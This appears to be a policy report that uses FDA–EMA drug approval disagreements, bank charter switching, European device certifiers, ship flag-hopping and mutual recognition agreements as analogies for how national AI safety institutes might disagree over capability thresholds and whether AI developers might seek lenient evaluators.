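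A high rate of agreement is also less impressive when both sides nearly always say yes. The National Academies found that between 2015 and 2020 each agency approved between 78% and 89% of applications for new active substances, depending on the type. If two agencies each approved 85% of applications at random, they would agree in

0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74.5%

of cases. On that assumption, 91% agreement covers about two-thirds of the distance between chance and complete agreement.

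For generic drugs, where the main question is whether a copy matches the original, the FDA found 95% agreement with the EMA between 2017 and 2020. The agencies agree much less often on questions they have to answer early. Both have schemes, Breakthrough Therapy in the United States and PRIME in the EU, that give extra support to drugs that look promising on preliminary evidence. *Considering Global Development* examined 176 products whose developers had asked both agencies for such support, including through a related American scheme for regenerative therapies. The agencies agreed on 112 (64%), with both granting 55 requests and both denying 57, counting withdrawn requests as denials. If they had granted requests at random at the same overall rates, they would have agreed on about half at most. A ruling on a new AI model is more like these early judgements than like the approval of a generic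 drug.

### What the rates leave out

A concordance rate covers only the products that both agencies judged. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that, among new drugs approved between 2013 and 2023, both agencies had approved 347 in that period, only the FDA had approved 185, and only the EMA had approved 42. Both agencies had therefore approved about 60% of the drugs counted.

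EMA refusals explain little of the gap between FDA and EMA approvals. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026) followed 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 of them had no EU authorisation for the same use. The EMA had refused nine, and companies had withdrawn 11 applications before a decision. The researchers excluded these 20 cases, as well as later withdrawals and suspensions and approvals that came late, which left 202. They concluded that in most of these the company had never applied in Europe, perhaps because it expected too little profit. A study of disagreements between AI institutes could similarly miss models that developers never gave to an institute, because those models produce no disagreement.

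When both agencies approve a drug, their approvals can still differ in what they allow and what evidence they rest on. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 cancer treatments that received expedited approval from the FDA between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. The EMA later approved 28, relying on the same main trials for 24 of them. Among those 24, it used a different patient population for 16, usually a broader one, and a different data cut-off date for 21, typically about six months later. Only one of the 28 approvals matched the FDA's in every respect the researchers checked.

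The FDA and the EMA may receive different evidence from the same trial. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on research by Elsallab and colleagues into cell and gene therapies. Of 20 trials that companies had submitted to both agencies, only four had the same clinical evidence in both submissions, and 13 differed in the number of patients. A researcher therefore has to check that both agencies had the same data before attributing a split decision to their judgement.

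### Aducanumab: a drug that cleared the plaques

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had the same entry criteria. The company stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure, then announced six months later that the prediction had been wrong for one of them.

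The trials measured decline on an 18-point scale, with higher scores meaning greater impairment. In *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) report that scores in EMERGE rose by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, so the drug appeared to slow decline by 22%, while ENGAGE showed no significant benefit. They also report that brain scans showed swelling in 35% of patients on the high dose across the two trials, though about three-quarters of these cases caused no symptoms.

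In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against approving Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Tristan Massie, the agency's own statistical analyst, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease, RAPS reported. The FDA approved it anyway on 7 June 2021 under accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation centre, explained the decision in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. One trial had succeeded and one had not, but the drug had reduced plaques in every study that measured them, and the FDA expected fewer plaques to mean slower decline. Biogen would have to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA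 had not asked its advisers about the surrogate endpoint.

The EMA's committee accepted that the drug reduced amyloid but reached the opposite conclusion from the FDA. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) explains that nobody had established a link between the reduction and clinical improvement, that the two trials had conflicting results, and that the swelling and bleeding visible on scans could cause harm. The committee recommended refusal on 16 December 2021. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application on 20 April 2022, before the re-examination had finished, according to EMA's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2022). The Commission never took a final decision, so the common claim that the EU refused aducanumab is inaccurate.

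The drug did poorly in the United States too. Several large hospital systems declined to offer it, the public insurer Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it. By then a congressional investigation had found the approval process "rife with irregularities", including unusually close collaboration between the agency and the company. Scientific judgement alone therefore doesn't explain why the two regulators decided differently.

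More data have narrowed the dispute over whether amyloid reduction is a valid surrogate for clinical benefit, but researchers still disagree. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* argues that amyloid reduction tracks clinical benefit across trials of several drugs, and treats the high-dose group in ENGAGE as an outlier, partly because a few of its patients declined extremely fast. Heidebrink and Paulson reply, in effect, that ENGAGE and the trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, all failed even though the drugs cleared about as much amyloid as those in the successful trials.

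### Lecanemab: a small benefit and a serious risk

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, also removes amyloid, but its main trial gave a clear result. After 18 months, scores had risen by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. The FDA gave it full approval on 6 July 2023.

The EMA's committee recommended refusal on 25 July 2024. It accepted that patients on the drug had declined less, but considered the difference too small to counterbalance the risk of serious side effects (EMA, 2024). When it reviewed aducanumab, the committee had doubted the benefit itself.

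The companies behind the drug asked for a re-examination. According to Dementia Researcher, the committee this time concentrated on the 1,521 participants who had one copy or no copy of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EMA committee rethinks stance and recommends Leqembi for Alzheimer’s disease* reports that swelling occurred in 8.9% of treated patients in this group and 12.6% of all treated patients. Since the trial had 1,795 participants, those figures imply that about one in three treated people with two copies had swelling. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended approval only for people with one copy or none.

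In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information. BioSpace's *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi’s European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion* reports that the committee stood by its recommendation, and the Commission authorised the drug that April. Britain's regulator had already adopted the same genetic limit. The American approval covers patients regardless of ApoE4 status, though many American doctors choose not to give the drug to people with two copies, according to Fierce Pharma's *EMA changes tune, endorses Eisai and Biogen's Leqembi in restricted Alzheimer's population*.

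After reviewing the same trial, the FDA approved the drug broadly, while the EMA's committee recommended refusal and then, within 16 weeks, a narrow approval. A similar drug, donanemab, followed much the same path. The FDA approved it in July 2024, and the EMA's committee recommended refusal in March 2025 and a restricted approval that July.

In an older case, the agencies disagreed on a simpler question, whether the drug worked. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease in 2017 because patients taking it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than patients on placebo. According to Brennan, the EMA's committee judged in 2019 that the main study had not shown that glutamine reduced crises or hospital visits.

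### Which disagreements would survive shared results

These cases and the concordance studies suggest six causes of disagreement. Each could also divide governments over whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold.

| Cause | Example from medicines | Equivalent for an AI model | Would sharing all results remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | The FDA waited for results that the EMA already had | One institute tests an earlier version | Usually |
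| Different reading of the same data | Glutamine | Evaluators disagree on whether a hacking task solved by a web search counts | Sometimes |
| Different weight on a surrogate | Aducanumab | Evaluators disagree on whether success in a simulated network predicts real break-ins | No |
| Different tolerance of risk or uncertainty | Lecanemab | Governments require different degrees of certainty before a halt | No |
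| Different legal standards | Special status for rare-disease drugs | Laws set different thresholds | No |
| Different local conditions | Patients in one region already have a good treatment | One country's hospitals run more vulnerable software | No |

*Considering Global Development* is the best check on how much sharing evidence could achieve, because its researchers could read the agencies' internal records. They examined 58 products that one agency had granted early support and the other had not. Companies had submitted different data for only seven of these, so identical submissions could have prevented at most 12% of the splits. Another 13 splits arose mainly because the agencies ran their schemes differently, and four mainly because patients in the two regions had different treatments available.

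Kashoki's results are more encouraging about sharing data, since the FDA reversed several initial refusals once it had the same data as the EMA. The two studies are reasonably consistent. Full applications come with years of trial results, and a regulator missing some of them can often get them. Early requests rest on thin evidence, so each agency has to rely more on its own judgement.

Some of the differences between the FDA and the EMA are written into statute. American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which has usually meant two well-controlled studies, or one with confirmatory evidence. Only the EU has a special route for drugs whose developers cannot collect comprehensive data, for example because the disease is too rare. The EU also limits its rare-disease incentives to drugs that offer a significant benefit over any existing treatment. Of the 543 rare-disease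 approvals that Ding and colleagues matched in Europe, 308 lacked rare-disease status there, partly because of such differences in the rules.

Two governments that agree on everything else can still decide differently if one tolerates more uncertainty than the other. Suppose Institutes A and C in the invented hacking case exchange all their logs, repeat each other's tests and agree that there is a 30% chance the model could break into a well-defended company network outside the laboratory. A's government orders a halt only if the chance is above 50%, while C's orders one at 10%. C's government will therefore order a halt and A's will not. Exchanging logs again won't resolve the disagreement, but a new test would if it moved the shared estimate above 50% or below 10%.

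Surrogates are a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. Nearly every test of a dangerous ability is a surrogate, because evaluators measure success on a simulated network or a harmless virus and infer what would happen with a real network or a dangerous virus. The FDA could order Biogen to run another trial to see whether patients on aducanumab declined more slowly. An institute can build more realistic simulations, but it cannot ethically run a confirmatory trial, because that would mean carrying out a real attack.

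### Living with separate decisions

The FDA and the EMA have tried for two decades to reduce their disagreements while still deciding separately. A confidentiality agreement signed in 2003 lets them exchange commercial secrets. By 2024 they had 31 "clusters", standing groups of specialists who meet regularly online to discuss subjects such as cancer or rare diseases. Regulators from Canada, Japan and Australia take part in some of them. Members can share draft reviews while an application is still open, but the EMA describes the clusters as "not forums for shared decision-making".

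Companies can also ask both agencies for advice at the same time while planning their trials. The agencies first confer, then meet the company, and each sends its own written response. This may let a company design one trial that answers both agencies' questions, although the agencies may still give different advice. Few companies use the service. The National Academies count 37 requests between 2017 and 2021, of which the agencies accepted 26.

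The agencies also rely on each other's factory inspections, under an agreement that spares manufacturers a second visit. They share the work of checking facts, but each judges for itself whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

AI institutes could copy much of this by exchanging drafts under confidentiality agreements and telling a developer, before testing starts, what evidence each of them would need. Separate final decisions are harder to copy. When the FDA approved aducanumab and the EMA's committee opposed it, doctors could prescribe the drug in the United States but not in France, and neither decision overrode the other. Governments can tolerate similar splits over the sale of an AI model, but not over a halt to training, which cannot vary by country.

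### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators mostly judge trials that the company has run, but AI institutes run their own tests, so they can disagree about the results as well as how to interpret them. The FDA–EMA record leaves out most disagreement about results and may therefore overstate how likely AI institutes are to agree.

However, an AI institute's question can be narrower. A drug regulator has to weigh benefits against harms, and the FDA and the EMA disagreed about that balance for lecanemab. An institute that only has to establish whether a model can complete a specified attack does not need to decide whether the model is worth the risk. That leaves less room for judgement, provided the threshold avoids vague words like "hardened".

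Drug and AI rules also differ in what happens when the evaluator is undecided. A company must show that its drug works and is acceptably safe before anyone may sell it, so the drug stays off the market if the regulator can't decide. Most AI rules let a developer release a model unless someone finds that it has crossed a threshold, so an institute's indecision leaves the model available. A pause commitment could reverse this by requiring a finding that the model is safe, but then two institutes would more often disagree about whether the evidence was good enough, as the drug agencies do.

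Finally, drug regulators have more time than evaluators of frontier AI models. In Kim and colleagues' sample, the median review of a cancer drug took 214 days at the FDA and 419 at the EMA, including time spent waiting for the company's answers. The EMA's committee took almost four months to reconsider lecanemab, and the drug did not change during that time, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within the same period.

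## Whether companies seek out the most lenient authority

When regulators can interpret the same evidence differently, a company has a reason to apply to the one most likely to approve. Drug makers gain little this way, because an American approval does not let them sell in the EU. An AI developer could gain more if its commitment to pause depended on an evaluator it could pick, because one lenient finding would let it keep training a model whose risks reach every country.

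### Two theories of competition between authorities

In a race to the bottom, one country relaxes a rule, companies move there, and other countries relax their own rules to win back the lost fees, jobs and taxes. This can happen only if moving costs a company less than the lenient treatment is worth, and if the authority gains from hosting it. The countries where the company sells must also accept the lenient decision. The race is more likely if most of the harm falls on foreigners, since voters at home have less reason to object.

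Some economists think the same competition is healthy. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes both sides of the debate in American banking, where a bank can choose between state and national supervision. Defenders say this choice lets banks escape an unreasonable supervisor and pushes authorities to drop useless rules. Critics expect what Whalen (2002) calls "competition in laxity".

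A strict authority can also raise standards in other countries. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because companies around the world follow EU rules even for products they sell elsewhere. Bradford expects it when a large market has strict rules and a capable regulator, when the rules protect consumers who cannot easily move, and when making a separate version for each market is expensive.

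A little arithmetic shows when a strict rule spreads. Suppose a company earns *S* in the strict market before paying a cost *F* to comply. Selling the compliant version everywhere would lose it *k* in other markets, while keeping a second version for those markets would cost *v*. Compared with leaving the strict market, it gains

*S* − *F* − *k* from one version, or *S* − *F* − *v* from two.

The strict rule therefore spreads if *k* is less than *v* and *F* + *k* is less than *S*. With *S* = 10, *F* = 3, *k* = 2 and *v* = 4, the company gains 5 from selling one version and 3 from selling two, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If *v* falls to 1, it gains 6 from selling two versions, so it sells the less strict one elsewhere.

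A developer can usually comply with a release rule only where it applies, at little cost, because it can block users by country. Doing the same with a training rule would mean paying for a second training run. So an EU training rule could shape the model everywhere, while an EU release rule might only delay its release there.

### Banks with two supervisors

American banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the healthier banks every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Agarwal and colleagues compared about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. The banks in this rotation could not choose their examiner, so the results cannot come from weak banks picking lenient examiners.

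Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, equivalent to marking it one grade lower in about one examination in ten. That gap is about a third of the usual variation in a bank's own ratings. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

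Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies were short of money and staff. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, so the problems federal examiners saw were probably real. An AI institute could be lenient for similar reasons, even if no developer asked it to be.

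The rotation shows a difference between authorities, but a company is shopping for leniency only if it acts on that difference. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examines banks that switched between national and state charters from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, about a third of those that stayed and about half of those that switched got a better rating.

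Healthier banks might have found it easier to switch, so Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Switching still had a large estimated effect, raising a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, which is hard to explain if they had deserved their better grades. The fee data were imperfect because Rezende had to apply the states' 2013 fees to earlier years, and the sample included only banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets.

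Ratings improved whether banks switched from national to state supervision or the other way, so the advantage did not depend on one side always being more lenient. Supervisors may have been generous to newcomers, who brought them fees, or may have known less about them. Vineyard Bank switched to a national charter in 2006 and failed in 2009. An official at its new supervisor told auditors that when the agency rated the bank, it had not known about some of the measures the previous supervisors had taken.

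Colonial Bank is a more suspicious case. Its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade the bank in 2008 when Colonial switched to a state charter, and the supervisor believed its own findings had prompted the switch. Colonial failed the next year. Congress responded to such cases in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains that the act generally forbids a bank from changing its charter while it is under a serious enforcement order. Under a similar rule for AI, an adverse finding would still apply if a company took its model to any new evaluator.

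A company may switch regulators for reasons other than leniency. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy* (Alix, 2026) quotes a banking lawyer who says some banks consider changing charter because they plan to merge or enter new markets.

### A hip implant that did not exist

Medical device manufacturers in Europe have more opportunity to shop for a lenient evaluator. The manufacturer of a high-risk device chooses and pays the notified body that certifies it, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) counted 78 of these bodies. Authorities, manufacturers and the notified bodies themselves reported significant differences in how thoroughly the bodies examined products.

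In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant, modelled on a real one that had been recalled worldwide. Their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), they presented the file to 14 notified bodies, which certify medical devices, in five countries. The reporters found that certifiers competed on price, speed and promised rates of success, and that a certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000. An official at a Czech certifier told them that the certifier was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'.

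The evidence is less clear on how close the hip came to market. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. A spokesman for another certifier, SGS, said its technical review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer. The test is good evidence that some certifiers sought business from customers whose product was dangerous, but weaker evidence that the hip would have reached patients.

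Certifiers' refusal rates also differ widely. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) asked 40 notified bodies about high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021, and 13 replied. One had issued 563 certificates and refused none, while another had issued 441 and refused 75, or about 15% of its decisions. The gap may reflect differences in the quality of the devices they received as well as in strictness. Refusal rates can also hide shopping for lenient certifiers, because strict certifiers would have had less to refuse if makers of weak devices had learned to avoid them.

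The EU has since made it harder to become a notified body. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the number under the old rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years, and only 11 were authorised under the new regulation by February 2020. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *16th NB survey* (2026) counts 51 under the current device rules.

Closing this route may have encouraged companies to use another. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* cites an estimate by the trade body MedTech Europe that larger manufacturers choose the EU for first launches nearly 50% less often than before. They increasingly launch in the United States first. But certifying a manufacturer's quality system in the EU had come to take 13–18 months, up from 6–12, and costs had risen. A company could reasonably avoid the wait and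 the expense even if it expected the same decision.

### Ships and the ports that inspect them

A shipowner can often register a vessel in a country that has no other connection to it. That country, called the flag state, earns registration fees and has the main responsibility for enforcing safety rules on board. Shipowners can change flags far more easily than manufacturers can move a factory to another country, so shipping seems prone to a race to the bottom.

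In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping* (2011), Cariou and Wolff used six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and to change classification society, the private body that certifies a ship's technical condition. Ships that had changed before were also more likely to change again. This pattern is consistent with owners seeking more lenient authorities, but worn ships may also be sold more often, and a new owner may prefer a different flag.

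Ports partly address this problem by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers ports in Canada and much of Europe. The Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 4.18% of them. They also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of results.

From 2023 to 2025, inspectors detained Cameroon-flagged ships in 32% of inspections (44 of 138) but Liberian-flagged ships in only 4.4% (276 of 6,319). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands all run large registries open to foreign owners. All three are on the white list, and together they accounted for about a third of all inspections, while the ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5%. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these percentages do not describe a typical ship, but they show that easy registration has not given every flag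 a record as bad as the worst. A registry with a good record can offer owners fewer delays in port.

Inspections may also improve the ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, examined 874 repeat inspections in Sweden and found 63% fewer faults the next time. Some of that fall could be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better at its next inspection.

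Port inspections miss ships that sail past without docking. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that its developer uses internally and never sells abroad, because a market country has no release at which to inspect it. The Paris MoU also warns about "false flags" and fraudulent certificates.

### Moving the company or its training

A frontier developer would find it very hard to move its headquarters to escape a strict government. It would have to persuade researchers to relocate, reassure investors and secure computing power in the new country. It would also escape fewer rules than a shipowner does by registering a ship in another country, because the EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell general-purpose models in the EU.

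An American developer would also need the US government's cooperation to move abroad. The export-control directive of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. A government with that power could probably stop a company from sending its model weights to a new headquarters abroad, and could restrict the company's supply of advanced American chips after it left.

The public cases of AI companies moving, or considering a move, concern rules other than danger thresholds. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state resisted the company's restructuring, though OpenAI said it had no plans to do so. That dispute was about charity law, and OpenAI would have remained under the same federal government in another state. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. After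 Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine the deal, so Manus was still subject to Chinese scrutiny after the move. Manus relied on other companies' models and had no frontier training operation to relocate. American limits on investment in Chinese AI are a more obvious reason for its move than any danger threshold.

A company can choose its base more easily within one legal system than between separate ones. Ireland led the WhatsApp case because the company had its main EU establishment there. A lenient regulator could explain why the company chose Ireland, but so could the country's taxes, language and workforce.

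Moving only the training costs less, since a developer can rent a data centre abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips unavailable to them in China. This shows that companies will move training when the reward is large enough, but the reward in this case was access to chips rather than a more lenient authority. OpenAI announced data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2025, and its need for more computing power is enough to explain them.

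American developers have so far had little reason to move training abroad to get a more lenient ruling, because no American law orders a halt when a model reaches a capability threshold. If Congress passed such a law, they would have more reason to use foreign data centres. But the United States could apply the law to American companies wherever they trained, and could make compliance a condition of exporting chips. A developer that moved training abroad might also have to satisfy both its own government and the host country's.

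### Choosing where and when to launch

Launch decisions are much easier to change. A developer can block a country with a setting on user accounts and reverse the decision within a day. The developer loses sales while the block is in place, and some customers may choose a rival. Since the start of 2025, Europeans have waited for several AI products or gone without them.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Available explanation |
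|---|---|---|
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost 12 weeks after the American launch | Unclear; Britain and Switzerland also waited |
| Meta's Llama 4 | The April 2025 licence excluded EU-based developers, though Europeans could use finished products built on the model | Meta had cited unpredictable EU regulation when it withheld an earlier model |
| ChatGPT Agent | Missed the July 2025 launch and arrived later | Unclear; Switzerland also waited |
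| Apple's live translation for AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | Apple blamed an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act |
| GPT-5.6 | Unavailable to the general public everywhere until July 2026 | A White House request |
| Mythos 5 | Limited to approved US organisations after the June 2026 suspension | US government restrictions |

None of these cases shows a developer avoiding a ruling on dangerous capabilities. The EU does not require approval before launch, so a company could not escape an approval decision by waiting. The Commission also could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models before August 2026. The Act does not fully explain where Sora and ChatGPT Agent launched, because both launches also left out Switzerland, which is not in the EU. Meta's wording suggests that legal uncertainty affected where it released models, but a company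 that cannot predict what a law requires may wait even if it expects to pass every test.

The delays do show that developers can easily separate markets, which weakens the Brussels effect for release rules, but there are signs of the effect elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose commitments extend to development, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has already written safety documents for the EU would rather not write another set, and OpenAI then asked California to accept a signature on the Code as compliance with the state's own requirements.

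Now that the Commission can enforce its rules, companies could use launch order to seek out a more lenient authority. A developer that expected trouble with the Commission could launch in the United States first, build a customer base and then argue that a European ban would come too late to prevent misuse. Or it could sell Europeans a weaker version and keep the strongest one for American customers or its own research. The early evidence is mixed. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited months for Mythos 5, partly because of the American export ban.

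### Choosing the evaluator

A developer may need only a new contract and some staff time to change evaluators. The company usually chooses who tests its model, and private evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. The fake hip exposed the same conditions among device certifiers. The main difference is that an AI evaluator's approval does not give access to a market, so a favourable finding is worth less. The finding would become much more valuable if a law or a pause commitment made it binding, and each additional evaluator a developer could try would raise the chance that one of them missed a danger.

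The public record contains no case of a frontier developer dropping an evaluator because of an adverse finding. UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. Meta said it favoured the American institute in 2024 because dealing with every jurisdiction was a burden.

Some evidence suggests that companies do not seek out the most lenient authority. Anthropic let METR publish a review that questioned Anthropic's conclusion on automated AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, although it could have used Irregular's finding to argue for a lower rating. However, both companies were ruling on their own models, so an adverse finding could not force either to stop. Outsiders would also probably never hear about a confidential test that a developer abandoned halfway through.

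The banking evidence suggests that a new evaluator can be too generous without meaning to be. If a developer moved from Institute C to Institute A after an adverse draft finding, A might not know which tools had brought out the dangerous ability. Like Vineyard's new supervisor, it would then be making an honest judgement without its predecessor's most useful information.

### What would reveal shopping

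Developers that depend on American chips, staff and capital could most plausibly seek leniency by choosing their evaluator and the order of countries in which they launch. Moving the company is the least plausible option, at least as a way to escape US jurisdiction. Moving training could become worthwhile if a country with plenty of chips offered a reliable exemption from a costly halt, but the United States would have to allow the chips to go there.

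To detect a search for lenient evaluators, outsiders would need a register of every test that developers commissioned, including those they ended early. They could then check whether developers changed evaluators more often after bad results. Suppose developers replaced the evaluator after 6 of 10 unfavourable draft reports but only 2 of 20 favourable ones. That would be a strong warning, though poor work by the evaluators could explain some of the changes. The warning would be more serious if models whose developers had changed evaluators later caused more incidents than other models with the same finding.

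Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. If developers didn't choose who tested their models, researchers could measure which evaluators were more lenient with similar models, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Researchers could then see whether developers preferred those evaluators when they had a choice.

Researchers could compare delays in European launches before and after August 2026. If delays grew longer for models with strong cyber abilities but not for ordinary products from the same companies, that would suggest developers were responding to the rules on dangerous capabilities. Researchers would first have to exclude cases in which a government had asked for the delay. Frontier developers are few and release only a handful of major models a year, so for some time internal messages about why a company changed its plans would probably be more informative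 than the statistics.

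## Whether mutual recognition has held up in other industries

A company gains little from a lenient authority unless other countries accept that authority's decision. Mutual recognition agreements require countries to accept at least some foreign assessments, and governments have used them for decades in electronics, medicines, aviation, IT security and chemicals. Several of these agreements have come under strain, so their history shows what governments do when they stop trusting a partner.

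### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In 1998 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, and the United States signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States*. Each side kept its own rules but promised to accept tests and inspections of imports that the other side's bodies had carried out against those rules. A German laboratory could test a telephone against American requirements, and American regulators would accept the result.

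The agreement covered six sectors, and only half of them worked as planned.

| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Took effect |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Took effect |
| Recreational boats | Took effect |
| Electrical safety | The EU suspended its obligations in January 2003 |
| Medical devices | Still in a transition period in late 2002; never took full effect |
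| Medicine factory inspections | Never fully implemented; the two sides rewrote the annex in 2017 |

The US trade representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes approvals of testing laboratories for the first two sectors. The laboratories' task was fairly easy, because an engineer measures a device's radio emissions against a numerical limit, and a second competent engineer should get nearly the same number. The medical devices annex required more trust because it covered inspection reports and certain product evaluations (FDA, 1998). Four years after the signing, a joint progress report by the FDA and its partners still described that annex as in transition.

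Electrical safety does not fit this explanation, since its tests are also technical. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) states that the United States had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising European testing bodies. It singles out the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, over its reliance on European authorities' on-site assessments of their own laboratories. The dispute over who could vouch for a laboratory therefore arose before the agreement could save anyone a test. Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* reports that OSHA later declined to adopt the EU's own system, in which manufacturers declare their own products safe.

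The 1998 agreement also let each side keep the final say over products while accepting the other's tests. A regulator could ban or recall a dangerous product immediately, as long as it explained why to the other side within 15 days. If one side challenged a testing body's competence and the joint committees could not settle the matter in about 20 days, the challenger could have the body suspended.

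### Two decades to trust a factory inspection

Inspectors check that medicine factories follow good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, records and quality control that keep each batch the same as the approved product. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) explains that the 2017 version of the annex drew on years of pilot projects between the two sides.

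This time, each side checked the other's inspectors before relying on them. The EU concluded in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. The FDA took longer because every EU country has its own inspectors. American observers joined European authorities' audits of one another, and the FDA then recognised countries in groups, starting in November 2017 and finishing with Slovakia on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the time for all 28 countries at five years.

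The agreement spares both sides duplicate inspections and frees inspectors for other work, according to the Belgian medicines agency's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (FAMHP, 2019). It also meant that importers no longer had to retest American-made medicines on arrival in the EU once the FDA had recognised every member state, according to *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019). Each batch still needs a certificate from its manufacturer, which must have carried out the controls in the United States.

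The two sides have since come to trust each other's inspections in more areas. The FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026, and from that day importers could stop retesting those products. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other parts of the world. But the agreement does not yet cover human vaccines, and both sides keep the right to inspect factories in each other's territory at any time. The agreement also hasn't faced a disaster that one side could blame on the other's inspectors, so it is better evidence that governments can build trust than that the trust would survive a serious failure.

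### How Europe came to rely on American checks of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX disaster tested mutual recognition in aviation. The authority in the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft normally certifies it first, and other authorities then validate that approval, usually without repeating all the work. *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes how this worked for the MAX. Under an agreement with the United States, EASA concentrated on new technical features it knew about, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration both approved the first model in March 2017.

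The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions, such as an approaching stall. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "Major" when it should have chosen a more serious category. The lower rating allowed a less rigorous analysis.

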